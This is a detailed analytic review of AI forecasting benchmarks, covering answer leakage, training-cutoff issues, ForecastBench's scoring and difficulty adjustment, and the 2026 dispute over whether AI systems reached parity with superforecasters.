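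*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) lets models search the live web and tries to filter the results. It tests 15 models in 27 configurations on 300 multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions from the FutureX archive, with three attempts at each question, for a total of 24,300 trials. The search tool returns only results dated before the day the question resolved, and a second model removes any that seem to contain later information. This filtering model sees neither the question nor the answer, so it can't favour evidence for one side.

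An audit of 10,000 results that had passed the filter found later facts in 137 of them, or 1.37%. People confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 results that the audit had cleared. A model reads several results for each question. If the leaks were spread at random, a model that read eight results would see at least one leak about 10% of the time, though not every leak gives away the answer. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reports a similar rate, 1.5%, for a separate system that also combined date limits with a filtering model.

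Ma and colleagues also measured how much the filter affected scores. Four models scored between 41 and 45 out of 100 without search, between 56 and 61 with filtered search, and between 72 and 74 with search restricted only by the date limit. Removing the filter raised scores by at least 12.6 points, more than the 11-point gap between the best and worst of the 27 configurations. A reader who didn't know which filter each team had used could therefore attribute a higher score to a better model when it came from leaked answers. The effect of leakage alone is probably smaller than these gains, because the filter discarded more than half of the results, including harmless ones such as schedules of coming events.

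The test also can't measure calibration, because the models pick answers without giving probabilities. They are allowed to use information from as late as the day before a question resolves, which makes the task easier than most forecasting. For one question about Monaco, a race report was already available on the last permitted day.

The Agentic Time Machine also filters the live web, but its filtering model is given the right answer. It removes any search result or page that reveals the answer or is dated after the cutoff. For a question about a football match between Coventry and Leicester, it removed a result headed "Coventry 2-1 Leicester" and an interview from two days after the match. Chai and colleagues chose this filter because date limits alone miss pages such as Yahoo Finance's tables of past share prices, which keep an old date in the search index while new prices appear every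 day.

On 61 questions from the FutureX archive, five models scored between 48 and 69 out of 100 with unrestricted web access and between 23 and 35 with the filter. Without any tools they scored between 10 and 15, so filtered web access still helped a lot. Part of the drop from unrestricted to filtered access may come from losing legitimate evidence. Chai and colleagues concede that the filter can block an old article that strongly hinted at the right outcome, which a good forecaster should find. It can also let through a later page that shows neither a date nor the answer.

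| Benchmark | What the agent reads | Main protection | How leaks can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTF-2 | Pages saved when the question was new | Frozen copies | Present-day search rankings |
| FutureSim | News articles, released day by day | Simulated date | Articles with wrong dates |
| OracleProto | Live search results | Date limit and a filter that can't see the question | 1.37% of results contained later facts |
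| Agentic Time Machine | Live search results and pages | Filter that knows the answer | Later pages with no visible date or answer |

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

None of these protections helps if the model learned the outcome in training. An obvious solution is to tell the model in the prompt that today is 1 October 2025 and that it should disregard everything after that date. This would make any old question usable again.

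*ExAnte* and *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, two 2026 studies cited by Ma and colleagues, both found that neither giving a model a past date nor asking it to ignore known outcomes reliably limited it to what it would have known at the time. BTF-2's agents work under a simulated date, yet Liptay and colleagues noticed that Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data run to January 2026, appeared to be using knowledge from after October 2025. In an earlier draft, they wrote more firmly that the model "showed leakage and cannot be evaluated on BTF-2".

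The likely reason is that a model doesn't store what it has learned by date. News from November may have changed how it predicts a government will behave, and it can't separate that change from what it learned earlier. People have the same trouble when they try to recall how likely something seemed before it happened. A model could also overcorrect for having learned about an event by giving it a low probability, which wouldn't be a real forecast either.

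Even a small effect from memory can spoil a comparison between models. Under the formula from Zhang and Stadie, if memory moves every forecast a tenth of the way towards the truth, the Brier score falls by 19%. For Opus 4.6 on BTF-2, that would be an improvement of 0.025, about twice its lead over Gemini.

### Why old questions expire

Since instructions fail, the dates themselves have to be right. Ma and colleagues write the condition as

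κ ≤ χ < τ

where κ is the model's training cutoff, χ is the last date from which it may use information, and τ is the date the question resolves. A new model usually has a later κ. Every question whose χ is earlier than that becomes unusable for the new model, although older models can still answer it.

Bench to the Future's questions have already become outdated twice. By April 2026, the first edition's questions, from early 2025, were older than most leading models' cutoffs. BTF-2 was also unsuitable for Opus 4.7 by then, only six months after FutureSearch had asked its questions. The third edition, BTF-3, has 2,386 questions dated late April or May 2026, including 371 that ask for a number. Software writes and settles the questions, so replacing them regularly is practical. Wang and colleagues can likewise rerun their question-writing software for any new date.

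Even BTF-3 is close to the limit, because Claude Opus 5, the best single model on it, has a training cutoff of May 2026. It scored 0.120 on a scale that combines both types of question, against 0.132 for Claude Opus 4.8. FutureSearch looked for signs that the outcomes were in its training data. It asked the model about five hard-to-guess events from May 2026, such as the winners of the Kentucky Derby and Eurovision, and the model got none right. The model's lead was no larger on questions that resolved soon after its cutoff, and it made fewer near-certain forecasts than most of the other models. On the questions where it beat the other models by the most, they had access to all the sources it relied on.

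These checks make it unlikely that Opus 5 had memorized many answers. They can't rule out an advantage from fresher knowledge, which also complicated Zhang and Stadie's check. FutureSearch acknowledges that fresher knowledge may also help a model aim its searches. Cutoffs on the leaderboard range from June 2025 to May 2026, so this advantage could account for part of the gap between an old model and a new one. Some developers don't publish a cutoff. FutureSearch estimated three by asking the models about events with known dates, and two of those models had given cutoffs that were wrong by months.

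### Comparing methods

Tests on past questions are best suited to comparing two versions of a system. Both versions answer the same questions from the same pages, so researchers can compare their scores on each question. This removes a lot of the noise caused by question difficulty, which accounted for 62% of the variation in performance in Murphy's data. The tests are also quick to run. FutureSearch reports that one pass through BTF-3, which then had 1,907 questions, took hours and cost about $2,000.

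These tests can show that a change helps one model but not another. FutureSearch ran two models in its own scaffold and in the one supplied by each model's developer. GPT-5.5 improved by 0.009 in its developer's scaffold, at about four times the cost, while Claude Opus 4.8 showed no significant change at the same high effort setting. Murphy had agents keep a running summary of the evidence with a probability attached, which added 3.0 points on the Brier Index for Gemini 3.1 Pro but gave no clear benefit for GPT-5.4. A team that had tried either change on only one model could have generalized wrongly from the result, and a live leaderboard would probably not have corrected the mistake.

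Such a test is much weaker evidence of how good AI forecasting is in general. BTF-2 covers a single three-month period, and most of its questions resolved No, which rewards a general lean towards No. FutureSearch found that most of Opus 5's biggest wins on BTF-3 were sceptical forecasts on questions with deadlines. It takes this as a sign of research skill, but a general lean towards No could produce some of the same wins. The BTF-2 results include no human scores on the same questions, so they cannot show that models match or beat people.

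Repeated use is also a problem, because a team that tries a hundred changes and keeps those that raise its score will keep some that help only on these particular questions. FutureSearch treats Metaculus's tournaments and ForecastBench as "the test of record" for its own forecaster because the outcomes are still unknown and someone else does the scoring.

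## ForecastBench: how it is built and scored

ForecastBench asks only about future events, so the answers cannot have leaked to the models. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in 2024 and holds a new round, with different questions, every two weeks. The benchmark compares models with superforecasters who made their forecasts in July 2024, on questions that the newest models have never answered. The institute therefore needs a way to compare scores from different question sets.

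### One round from start to finish

Every night the institute's software adds questions to a bank and drops those that have resolved. For each round it draws 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions.

The market questions come from four public sites: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. ForecastBench calls all four markets, although Metaculus collects forecasts rather than bets. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025), give examples from the round of 28 September 2025. One question asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030, and another whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties between 2 June and 30 September, a period with only two days left. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an outside analysis of the benchmark's published data,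 found that half the market questions were nearly settled, with a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

Each market question comes with the market's price on the day the question is drawn, ten days before forecasts are due. ForecastBench calls this price the "freeze value". In July 2024, for example, one question was whether a politician in a G20 country would blame a deepfake for losing a major election before 2025, and its freeze value was 29%. Forecasters give a single probability for each market question.

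Software writes the dataset questions by filling in templates with data from five public sources: ACLED, which records armed conflict and protests; FRED, which publishes economic statistics; DBnomics, which collects many kinds of official statistics; Yahoo Finance; and Wikipedia. An example from Karger and colleagues is whether the average temperature at Abbeville, in northern France, would be higher on a later date than on 21 July 2024. Forecasters saw a recent reading, 17.95°C, and answered for eight dates between 28 July 2024 and 19 July 2034. These eight forecasts differ greatly in difficulty. The first requires a weather forecast, the answer for January 2025 is almost certainly No, and the forecast for July 2034 can be based only on the climate record.

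The software originally drew equal numbers of questions from each source. Without that rule, most of the dataset questions would have been about conflict, because ACLED supplied 3,220 of the 4,375 in the 2024 question bank.

Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* (2025), set out the timetable for a round:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| −10 | The software draws the questions and records the shown prices |
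| 0, at 00:00 UTC | The institute publishes the questions |
| 0, at 23:59 UTC | Forecasts are due |
| 1 | The institute publishes all the forecasts |
| 14 | Scoring begins |
| 50 | New systems enter the main ranking |

Teams get only one day so that they can't easily answer by hand or game the test. The 50-day wait exists because early rankings are unstable. According to Dominus's summary of the institute's analysis, even after 50 days only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter on market questions stay there.

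Many questions remain open for much longer. In the original design, the software scored an open market question by the squared distance between the forecast and the market's latest price. This gives early results but favours forecasters who stay close to the market price. Dataset questions count only once a resolution date has passed, so the scores so far mostly measure short-range forecasting.

The 2024 rounds also included 500 questions that each combined two standard ones, such as whether the US would enter a recession and whether its stock market would reach a record high. Systems had to give probabilities for all four combinations of outcomes. A pair of dataset questions therefore took 32 forecasts, and Karger and colleagues put the total for a round at about 11,250. Models handled the pairs badly, and including them widened the best model's gap to the superforecasters from 0.026 to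 0.054, even though the researchers had calculated the human forecasts for each pair as if the two events were unrelated. Rounds now contain only the 500 single questions.

### The human survey of July 2024

All the human scores on the leaderboard in August 2026 came from the original surveys of 500 people from the public and 39 superforecasters. The surveys' 200 questions came from the July 2024 round, and about half were market questions. The institute recruited members of the public through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants, and paid them $10 for the main survey. The superforecasters received at least $1,000 each, plus bonuses for accuracy. They first answered 20 questions alone, and could then see one another's forecasts, discuss the questions and answer extra ones. Each question got at least 40 answers from the public, but some got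 only three from superforecasters.

Both groups saw the shown prices. One superforecaster, whom Dominus quotes, wrote: "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

The overall score is the average of the scores on the two question types. Breaking it down shows where the models of 2024 were weak:

| Brier score (lower is better) | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
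| Superforecasters' median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public's median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with shown prices | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet without shown prices | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already forecast more accurately than the public on dataset questions, but it was less accurate than the public on market questions, even when it was given the market price. Giving the models recent news articles did not help, which suggests that they not only lacked evidence but also used it poorly.

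These scores cover forecasts for dates up to 180 days ahead. Good Judgment has since criticized the survey's conditions, and the institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

### Three leaderboards

Since October 2025, ForecastBench has had separate leaderboards for models and for complete systems. The Baseline leaderboard tests language models without tools, scaffolds or extra training, and without showing them market prices. The Tournament leaderboard allows all three and provides the prices. Comparisons with superforecasters use the Tournament leaderboard because it includes human scores.

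A third, preliminary leaderboard ranks new systems on dataset questions alone. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), a system appears there once at least 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, typically about ten days after submission.

Models score much higher when they are shown the price. The institute runs its own models on the same questions with and without it. Dominus compared 2,916 such pairs and found that the price typically added about 16 points on the Brier Index, which runs from 0 to 100. Without it, the models scored 51.5, barely better than if they had always answered 50%.

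Some of that improvement came from copying market prices. GPT-4.5 led the AI systems on market questions in October 2025, although it was older than many of its rivals. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between its forecasts and the market prices it was shown, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. They note that a system with internet access could copy more effectively by looking up newer prices, since those shown were ten days old. The Baseline leaderboard is therefore a better guide to a model's own judgment on market questions, but the institute told Dominus that it plans to retire that leaderboard.

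### Adjusting for difficulty

Forecasters who answered different questions can't be compared on their raw Brier scores, because some questions are harder than others. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. On those 57, the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.0830 and the market prices scored 0.1003. Lower scores are better, so the superforecasters beat the market. But these questions were unusually hard, and the market prices averaged 0.0769 across all the market questions in the pool. Comparing the superforecasters' score with that average would wrongly put the market ahead.

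The institute corrects for this by subtracting each question's difficulty from the forecaster's score on it:

adjusted Brier score = average of (sⱼ − γⱼ) + C

Here sⱼ is the forecaster's Brier score on question j, γⱼ is the question's difficulty, and C is the average difficulty of all questions in the pool. Adding C gives each forecaster's expected score on questions of average difficulty.

On the Tournament leaderboard, the difficulty of a market question is the Brier score of the market's own price on the day forecasts were due. The institute then converts the adjusted score to the Brier Index. For the superforecasters in August 2026, the calculation was:

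0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173

−0.0173 + 0.0769 = 0.0596

(1 − √0.0596) × 100 ≈ 75.6

The negative number in the first line means that the superforecasters beat the market. The size of their lead is uncertain because there are only 57 questions, and Dominus's 95% interval for it runs from 0.002 to 0.035. A forecaster who matched the due-date price on every question would have an adjusted score of 0.0769, or 72.3 on the index. That is a slightly harder standard than matching the shown price, which is ten days older and less accurate.

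Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty with a statistical model called two-way fixed effects:

score of forecaster i on question j = αᵢ + γⱼ + error

αᵢ measures how badly forecaster i does in general, and γⱼ measures how hard question j is. The software estimates all the α's and γ's together from everyone's scores. If most forecasters do worse on question j than they usually do, γⱼ will be high. The Baseline leaderboard uses this method for market questions too, because the models on it can't look up market prices.

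This lets the institute compare forecasters with no questions in common, provided that other forecasters' answers link them. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters answered none of the same questions, but some older models answered questions from both the superforecasters' round and later rounds. Each extra link adds error. The method also relies on a model's skill staying constant, but its knowledge goes out of date and its forecasts probably get worse. The institute therefore excludes models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff.

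The institute tested the adjustment in simulations where it knew the correct ranking of forecasters. According to Dominus, it reported these rank correlations between the correct ranking and the one each scoring method produced:

| Scoring method | Rank correlation with the correct ranking |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer score (Metaculus's comparison with other forecasters on the same question) | 0.81 |
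| Brier skill score (comparison with a reference forecast) | 0.78 |
| Plain Brier score | 0.64 |

This is good evidence for adjusting scores instead of using raw ones. It is weaker evidence about any particular pair of forecasters, because a simulation depends on its makers' assumptions about question difficulty. One such assumption is that a forecaster's lead over the market doesn't depend on how hard the question is, but Dominus tested this on real forecasts and found that it is false. When the market's Brier score on a question is higher by 0.10, the average forecaster's is higher by only about 0.07, so hard questions make forecasters look better relative to the market. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions would change their score only slightly, from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

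### Reading the Brier Index

The institute adopted the Brier Index in March 2026 because few people find squared probabilities intuitive. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds explain that a forecaster would score 70.6 by giving a 70.6% chance to every event that happens and a 29.4% chance to every event that doesn't. A score of 70.6 does not mean that 70.6% of the forecasts were right.

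ForecastBench's developers first wrote that the index was a proper scoring rule, but corrected this after two readers objected. On a single question, the index is equivalent to scoring by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which is not proper. The problem shrinks quickly as questions are added. In their example of ten independent questions, each with a 70% chance, the forecast with the best expected score is very close to 70%. The rankings are unaffected because the software averages the Brier scores before converting them to the index.

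A bigger problem is that the index can change even when forecasts don't. The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August. Their lead over the market was the same on both dates, but the pool average C had risen by 37% as harder questions resolved. Scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same day.

Percentage comparisons shift in the same way. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, reported that the best AI system scored 75.8 on market questions in April and the superforecasters scored 80.3. It converted these to Brier scores of 0.059 and 0.039 and concluded that the AI's error rate was about 50% higher. The April figures were accurate, but with August's pool average, the same 0.020 gap would have made the AI's Brier score only a third higher.

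### Results up to mid-2026

| Published | Best AI system | Its Brier score | Superforecasters' score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (unadjusted) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.122 | 0.096 | 0.026 |
| October 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.101 | 0.081 | 0.020 |
| March 2026 | Grok 4.20 (preview) and Cassi's system, tied | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.017 |

The gap to the superforecasters is more informative than the raw scores, since the superforecasters' score rose from 0.081 to 0.086 without any new forecasts. In October 2025 the gap was 0.020, smaller than the 0.030 improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. By then, the public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd.

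Until then the ranking contained only the institute's own runs, which used simple prompts and no news. The institute then invited outside teams to compete, and two soon beat all of its runs. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, January 2026) describes their methods. xAI gave an early version of Grok 4.20 search tools and the ability to run code, and averaged eight forecasts per question. Cassi, a forecasting company, had OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 make forecasts from filtered search results, and used another model to combine them. When the result was far from the market price, a model reviewed it and could change it. This review improved Cassi's score by almost 0.01, more than half of the remaining gap to the superforecasters.

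Early results on the preliminary leaderboard were less reliable. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters there, but three of them had dropped back by mid-April as more questions resolved. In May, AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions.

### The projection of parity

Karger and colleagues made the first projection in 2024, based on the amount of computation used to train a model. They estimated that models would match superforecasters at about 6 × 10²⁶ operations. The upper end of the 95% interval was about 900 times the lower end.

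In October 2025 Bastani and colleagues instead fitted a straight line over time to the scores of the best models to date, which were improving by about 0.016 a year. They projected that the models would match the superforecasters' score in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. They concluded that the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected parity in one to two years, was closer to being right than Nate Silver, who by then expected it in 10 to 15.

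The interval is wide because progress is slow relative to the uncertainty in the scores. At 0.016 a year, an error of 0.008 in the height of the fitted line moves the date by six months. Starting from GPT-4.5's own score instead of the line would also change the date. Its gap of 0.020 would take 15 months to close at that rate, which gives May 2026, counting from its release in February 2025.

Separate trend lines for the two question types gave earlier parity dates than the combined line, March 2026 for market questions and June 2026 for dataset questions. The combined date was later because different models held the records on each type, and overall parity requires one system that is good at both. The market date was doubtful because price copying had affected the scores behind it. On the Baseline leaderboard, where models couldn't see the market price, their scores on market questions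 were improving by 0.036 a year, more than twice the rate when they could see it.

The January 2026 update again projected parity in November 2026. By March the projected date was March 2027. Switching from the Brier score to the Brier Index moved it to May 2027 with no new data, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other. Kučinskas and colleagues caution that the intervals cover only the uncertainty in fitting a line to a small number of models over about two years, not the possibility that progress speeds up or slows down. The projection for dataset questions was only a month too late. The overall projections were probably too late as well, since the institute announced in July 2026 that AI systems had likely reached parity.

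## ForecastBench: the claim of parity with superforecasters and the dispute over it

The Forecasting Research Institute reported on 16 July 2026 that several systems on the Tournament leaderboard were "statistically indistinguishable from superforecaster-level accuracy". Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had announced shortly before that AI superforecasters were here. The leading system was a new version of Cassi's, which still combined several models but gathered and organized information better than the January version. The others were two submissions from xAI and one from Google DeepMind. One-sided tests for a difference in accuracy from the superforecasters gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind.

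Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, as only one other entry, an anonymous one, had done. The institute gave particular weight to this result. Models may have an advantage on dataset questions, which reward looking up figures and calculating base rates, while market questions often require judgment about events with no close precedent. Dominus dates the change of lead to 29 June. The name of Cassi's entry contains the date 10 May, when ForecastBench held a round, and 29 June is exactly 50 days later, so Cassi seems to have taken the lead on the first day it was eligible for the ranking.

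On dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. The top three came from Torchcast, whose agents divide up the research and analysis for each question. Until shortly before, only one submission had ranked above the superforecasters, a Google DeepMind entry called green-tree. The institute expected many of the 17 to stay ahead, but three of the four Google DeepMind models that led this leaderboard in March had dropped back within weeks.

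In its announcement, the institute cautioned that the human forecasts dated from 2024, that the statistical link to them becomes less reliable with time, and that rankings could change as more questions resolved. It added that the confidence intervals overlapped so much that the results fitted parity better than an AI lead. It also pointed out that AI systems can score higher than the superforecasters, so the benchmark can still measure further progress.

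### Why a high p-value does not show equality

Cassi's p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. The gap is no reason to think they differ. But the high p-value doesn't show that they are equally accurate, because a small or noisy sample can produce one even when forecasters differ. On a test of three questions, for example, almost any two forecasters would be statistically indistinguishable.

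The p-values for xAI and Google DeepMind fit the parity claim less well. Chance alone would produce gaps at least as large as theirs about one time in six or seven. That falls well short of the usual 5% standard for declaring a difference, but it is mild evidence that the superforecasters were still ahead of those systems.

Dominus's figures for the market questions show roughly how much noise there is. Cassi's Brier score was 0.0220 better than the market's (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403), and the superforecasters' was 0.0173 better (95% interval 0.0016 to 0.0354). Each lead therefore has a standard error, the typical size of its chance error, of about 0.009. Cassi and the superforecasters answered different questions, so their errors are roughly independent, and the difference between the two leads has a standard error of about 0.012. If the superforecasters were really better by 0.010,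 a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect this only about one time in five, and otherwise the two would be "statistically indistinguishable".

To support a claim of equality, researchers need an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, they choose a margin δ, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then test whether the data rule out both a lead of δ or more and a deficit of δ or more. At the 5% level, this requires

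−δ < d − 1.645 × SE and d + 1.645 × SE < δ

where d is the observed difference and SE is its standard error. In other words, the whole 90% confidence interval must fit inside the margin.

On the market questions, d is 0.0047 in Cassi's favour, with an interval from about 0.016 worse than the superforecasters to 0.025 better. Cassi would not pass even with a margin of 0.015, which is how much worse the public's median forecast was than the superforecasters' on market questions in the 2024 survey. With a margin of 0.010, testing Cassi on more questions would not help, because the superforecasters' score is too uncertain. It is based on 57 resolved questions, and they would need at least 115.

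A claim of equivalence depends on the margin as much as on the sample size. One of the 2024 papers that FutureSearch criticized claimed equivalence, but its margin of 0.081 was far too wide. The institute's announcement gave no margin, so "parity" there means only that the test found no significant difference.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment published *Not So Fast* eight days after the announcement. The company sells superforecasters' services and stands to lose business if clients decide that software is as good. That is a reason to check its arguments carefully, but some of them are sound.

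Its main complaint was that the institute had compared AI systems that keep improving with "a frozen human baseline from a single 2024 engagement". The institute had acknowledged this in its caveats, and Bastani and colleagues had written in October 2025 that the comparison with GPT-4.5 was "fully extrapolated through intermediate models". Human forecasting skill has probably not changed much in two years, except where forecasters now use AI. The greater problem is that the AI systems and the human forecasters did not answer any of the same questions.

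On market questions, the 2024 and 2026 results are compared through market prices. The superforecasters beat the 2024 prices by 0.017 and Cassi beat the 2026 prices by 0.022, but this comparison is fair only if the markets were equally hard to beat in both years. The superforecasters' resolved questions also could have taken up to two years to settle, while Cassi's had taken three months at most by the time of Dominus's analysis, if Cassi first entered in May. Subtracting the market's score adjusts for the difficulty of each question, but an AI system's lead over the market may well be larger on questions that settle soon.

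Good Judgment contrasted this with Metaculus, which collects new human forecasts for its tournaments. Good Judgment wrote that Metaculus's Pro forecasters had been leading the bots "by a large margin". That argument is now much weaker. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the Pros finished the summer tournament 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots, with a p-value of 0.935.

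The company also objected that superforecasters in the 2024 survey had worked "largely alone, with minimal updating". They normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts, and randomized trials in the Good Judgment Project, the research programme from which the company grew, found that teams consistently beat individuals. In its April critique, Good Judgment added that the superforecasters in the survey had faced many questions under severe time pressure, with an average of only about eight forecasters per question. Even a basic job for a client usually has 16 or more, as well as reviewers who challenge the forecasts.

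This is only partly true of the survey, because the superforecasters had nine days and, after their first 20 questions, could read and discuss one another's forecasts. Their score also comes from their median forecast, so it already has much of the benefit of a crowd. Doubling a group from eight to 16 roughly halves the part of the squared error that comes from individual quirks, but doesn't reduce the part that comes from shared mistakes. A full Good Judgment team would probably have scored better, but nobody has measured how much better on these questions.

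Some readers thought the comparison was unfair to the models instead. A commenter called aog, responding to Bastani and colleagues in October 2025, pointed out that the institute was comparing a single model's forecast with the median of a crowd. This objection is weaker for systems such as Cassi's, which are themselves a kind of crowd.

Both complaints are about which human performance should count. The July result compares AI systems with a small group of superforecasters who each answered once. It provides little evidence of how the systems compare with a team that works on a question for months or with a typical superforecaster working alone.

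### Whether the questions are the right ones

Good Judgment takes its topics from decision-makers, and wrote that forecasting otherwise risks becoming "a parlor game". It quoted two of the institute's examples of market questions: whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports and climate databases provide the answers, so these questions resemble dataset questions more than the novel political problems that clients bring.

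These examples weaken the institute's reason for giving special weight to Cassi's lead on market questions. They don't show that most of the market questions are like this, and in April Good Judgment accepted that some resembled its clients' problems. A separate score for questions that need political judgment would help settle the matter, but the July announcement did not include one. Good Judgment's own evidence is thin, because it gave no figures when it wrote that language models had not equalled superforecasters in its client work, and it acknowledged that the sample was small.

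In April the company had also complained that AI developers could "teach to the test", because they now know the types of dataset question and the sources that settle them, which were new to the superforecasters in 2024. Developers can practise on old questions about, say, the number of riots in the Philippines, but they still have to predict next month's number, so a team that improves this way has learned to forecast riots. Readers may assume, perhaps wrongly, that the skill carries over to very different questions.

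ForecastBench also did not test forecasts in the form that most of Good Judgment's clients want. Their questions usually have several possible answers or a numerical one, while ForecastBench's have only two possible answers. The institute planned to add quantile questions in autumn 2026, in which a forecaster gives, for example, the value that a share price has a 95% chance of staying below. It also planned to update the dataset questions.

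The company's last objection was that the institute had left "entirely unexplored" whether the top systems made their own forecasts or were "aggregating market prices with extra steps". The company also cited a Financial Times test on interest rates in which an AI system that relied on market prices only matched the market.

"Entirely unexplored" was too strong, because the institute had already reported GPT-4.5's near-perfect correlation with market prices and had kept a separate leaderboard for models that could not see them. In January, Bastani and colleagues had also described how Cassi checks its forecasts against the market price. But the July announcement did not report how much of Cassi's market score came from its own forecasting and how much from the price.

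### What the market scores measure

A month later Dominus analysed 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions and calculated what a system would score by submitting the shown price unchanged. On 3,175 questions with both prices available, the shown price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the price on the due date, ten days later, had 0.0767. The difference is 0.0076. Adding it to the pool's average difficulty and converting to the Brier Index gives

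0.0769 + 0.0076 = 0.0845

(1 − √0.0845) × 100 ≈ 70.93

Dominus calls this the "copier line", and it is the score for adding nothing to the price.

| Market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Shown price, submitted unchanged | 70.9 |
| Institute's own models with the shown price (median) | 68.1 |
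| Institute's own models without it (median) | 51.5 |
| Always answering 50% | about 50 |

The institute's own models would have done better by simply repeating the market price. Their changes to it raised the Brier score, where lower is better, from about 0.085 to about 0.102. Without the price they scored 51.5, so nearly all of their apparent skill on market questions came from having the price in the prompt. These runs had simple instructions and no search, so they are a poor guide to what Cassi's system can do.

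Cassi scored more than four points higher than it would have by copying the price on the due date, so copying alone cannot explain the result unless Cassi was also lucky. Cassi may well have started from the price and adjusted it, but the superforecasters could see prices too.

Some other highly ranked entries stay closer to market prices. Dominus found that several of the top 30 entries, all from outside teams, gave forecasts within half a percentage point of the market price on 41% to 67% of questions. Dominus treats these figures only as a measure of resemblance, not of copying, because half of the market questions have prices close to 0% or 100%, where independent forecasters would often agree with the market to within half a point.

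Dominus found that, of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price and none scored significantly better. The analysis recalculated each entry's score on 2,000 random resamples of its questions, a method called bootstrapping. With 527 entries, a few will beat the market by luck, so Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg method to limit the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%.

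Dominus describes these entries as having scored worse than the price they were shown, but the test compared them with the due-date price, which is more accurate and which ForecastBench did not give to anyone. A system that always submitted the shown price would score 0.0076 worse on average than the due-date price, and with enough questions it would count among the 442. The copier line gives a fairer measure of how many systems fail to improve on the price they receive. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored at or below that line, or 75% instead of 84%.

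The absence of winners is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the method could not have identified a lone winner, however good it was. With 2,000 resamples, the lowest possible p-value is 0.0005, but a single entry would have needed a p-value below 0.000095 to count as a winner after the correction. At least six entries would have needed the lowest possible p-value before any of them counted.

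Before correction, Cassi's p-value for beating the market was 0.004 and the superforecasters' was 0.017. Dominus argues that these p-values need no correction because other people had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its comparison group in 2024, but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out for its high score. Many of the same forecasts produced both that score and the p-value.

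Evidence on models in general is less favourable. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from Vaticinus Research, examined 25 ForecastBench rounds and found that a model's forecast gives almost no improvement to a prediction by someone who already knows the market price. Larger models did no better. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much, though this comes from a single round. The preprint is dated 13 June, about two weeks before Cassi's new system appeared on the leaderboard. Its finding is compatible with Cassi's result if Cassi's searches and its way of combining forecasts add information that a model alone does not.

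### How the changing index hid AI progress

Between April and August 2026 the superforecasters' index on market questions fell by 4.7 points, although their forecasts never changed. As harder questions resolved, the pool average that the institute adds back rose from 0.0562 to 0.0769. The same average applies to every entry, so the rise did not help Cassi overtake the superforecasters, but it did hide how much the best AI score had improved. The leading system scored 75.8 in April and 76.6 in August. With the pool average removed, the April system was about 0.002 worse than the market and the August one was 0.022 better. Bastani and colleagues had estimated progress on market questions at 0.015 a year, so this was more than a year's progress in four months. Better models and methods may explain some of the jump, but a gain that large probably includes some luck.

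### What superforecasters expected

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In results published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI systems to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public 2033.

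The institute called superforecasters the "most bullish" group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that many of those who gave early dates also thought the milestone would mean little. They expected AI to do well on weather, sport and finance, where it has plenty of data, and poorly on political questions where data are scarce. Others expected the final improvement to be slow. One wrote that it would be "brutally hard for AI", because it would take excellent calibration and the restraint to avoid unjustified confidence.

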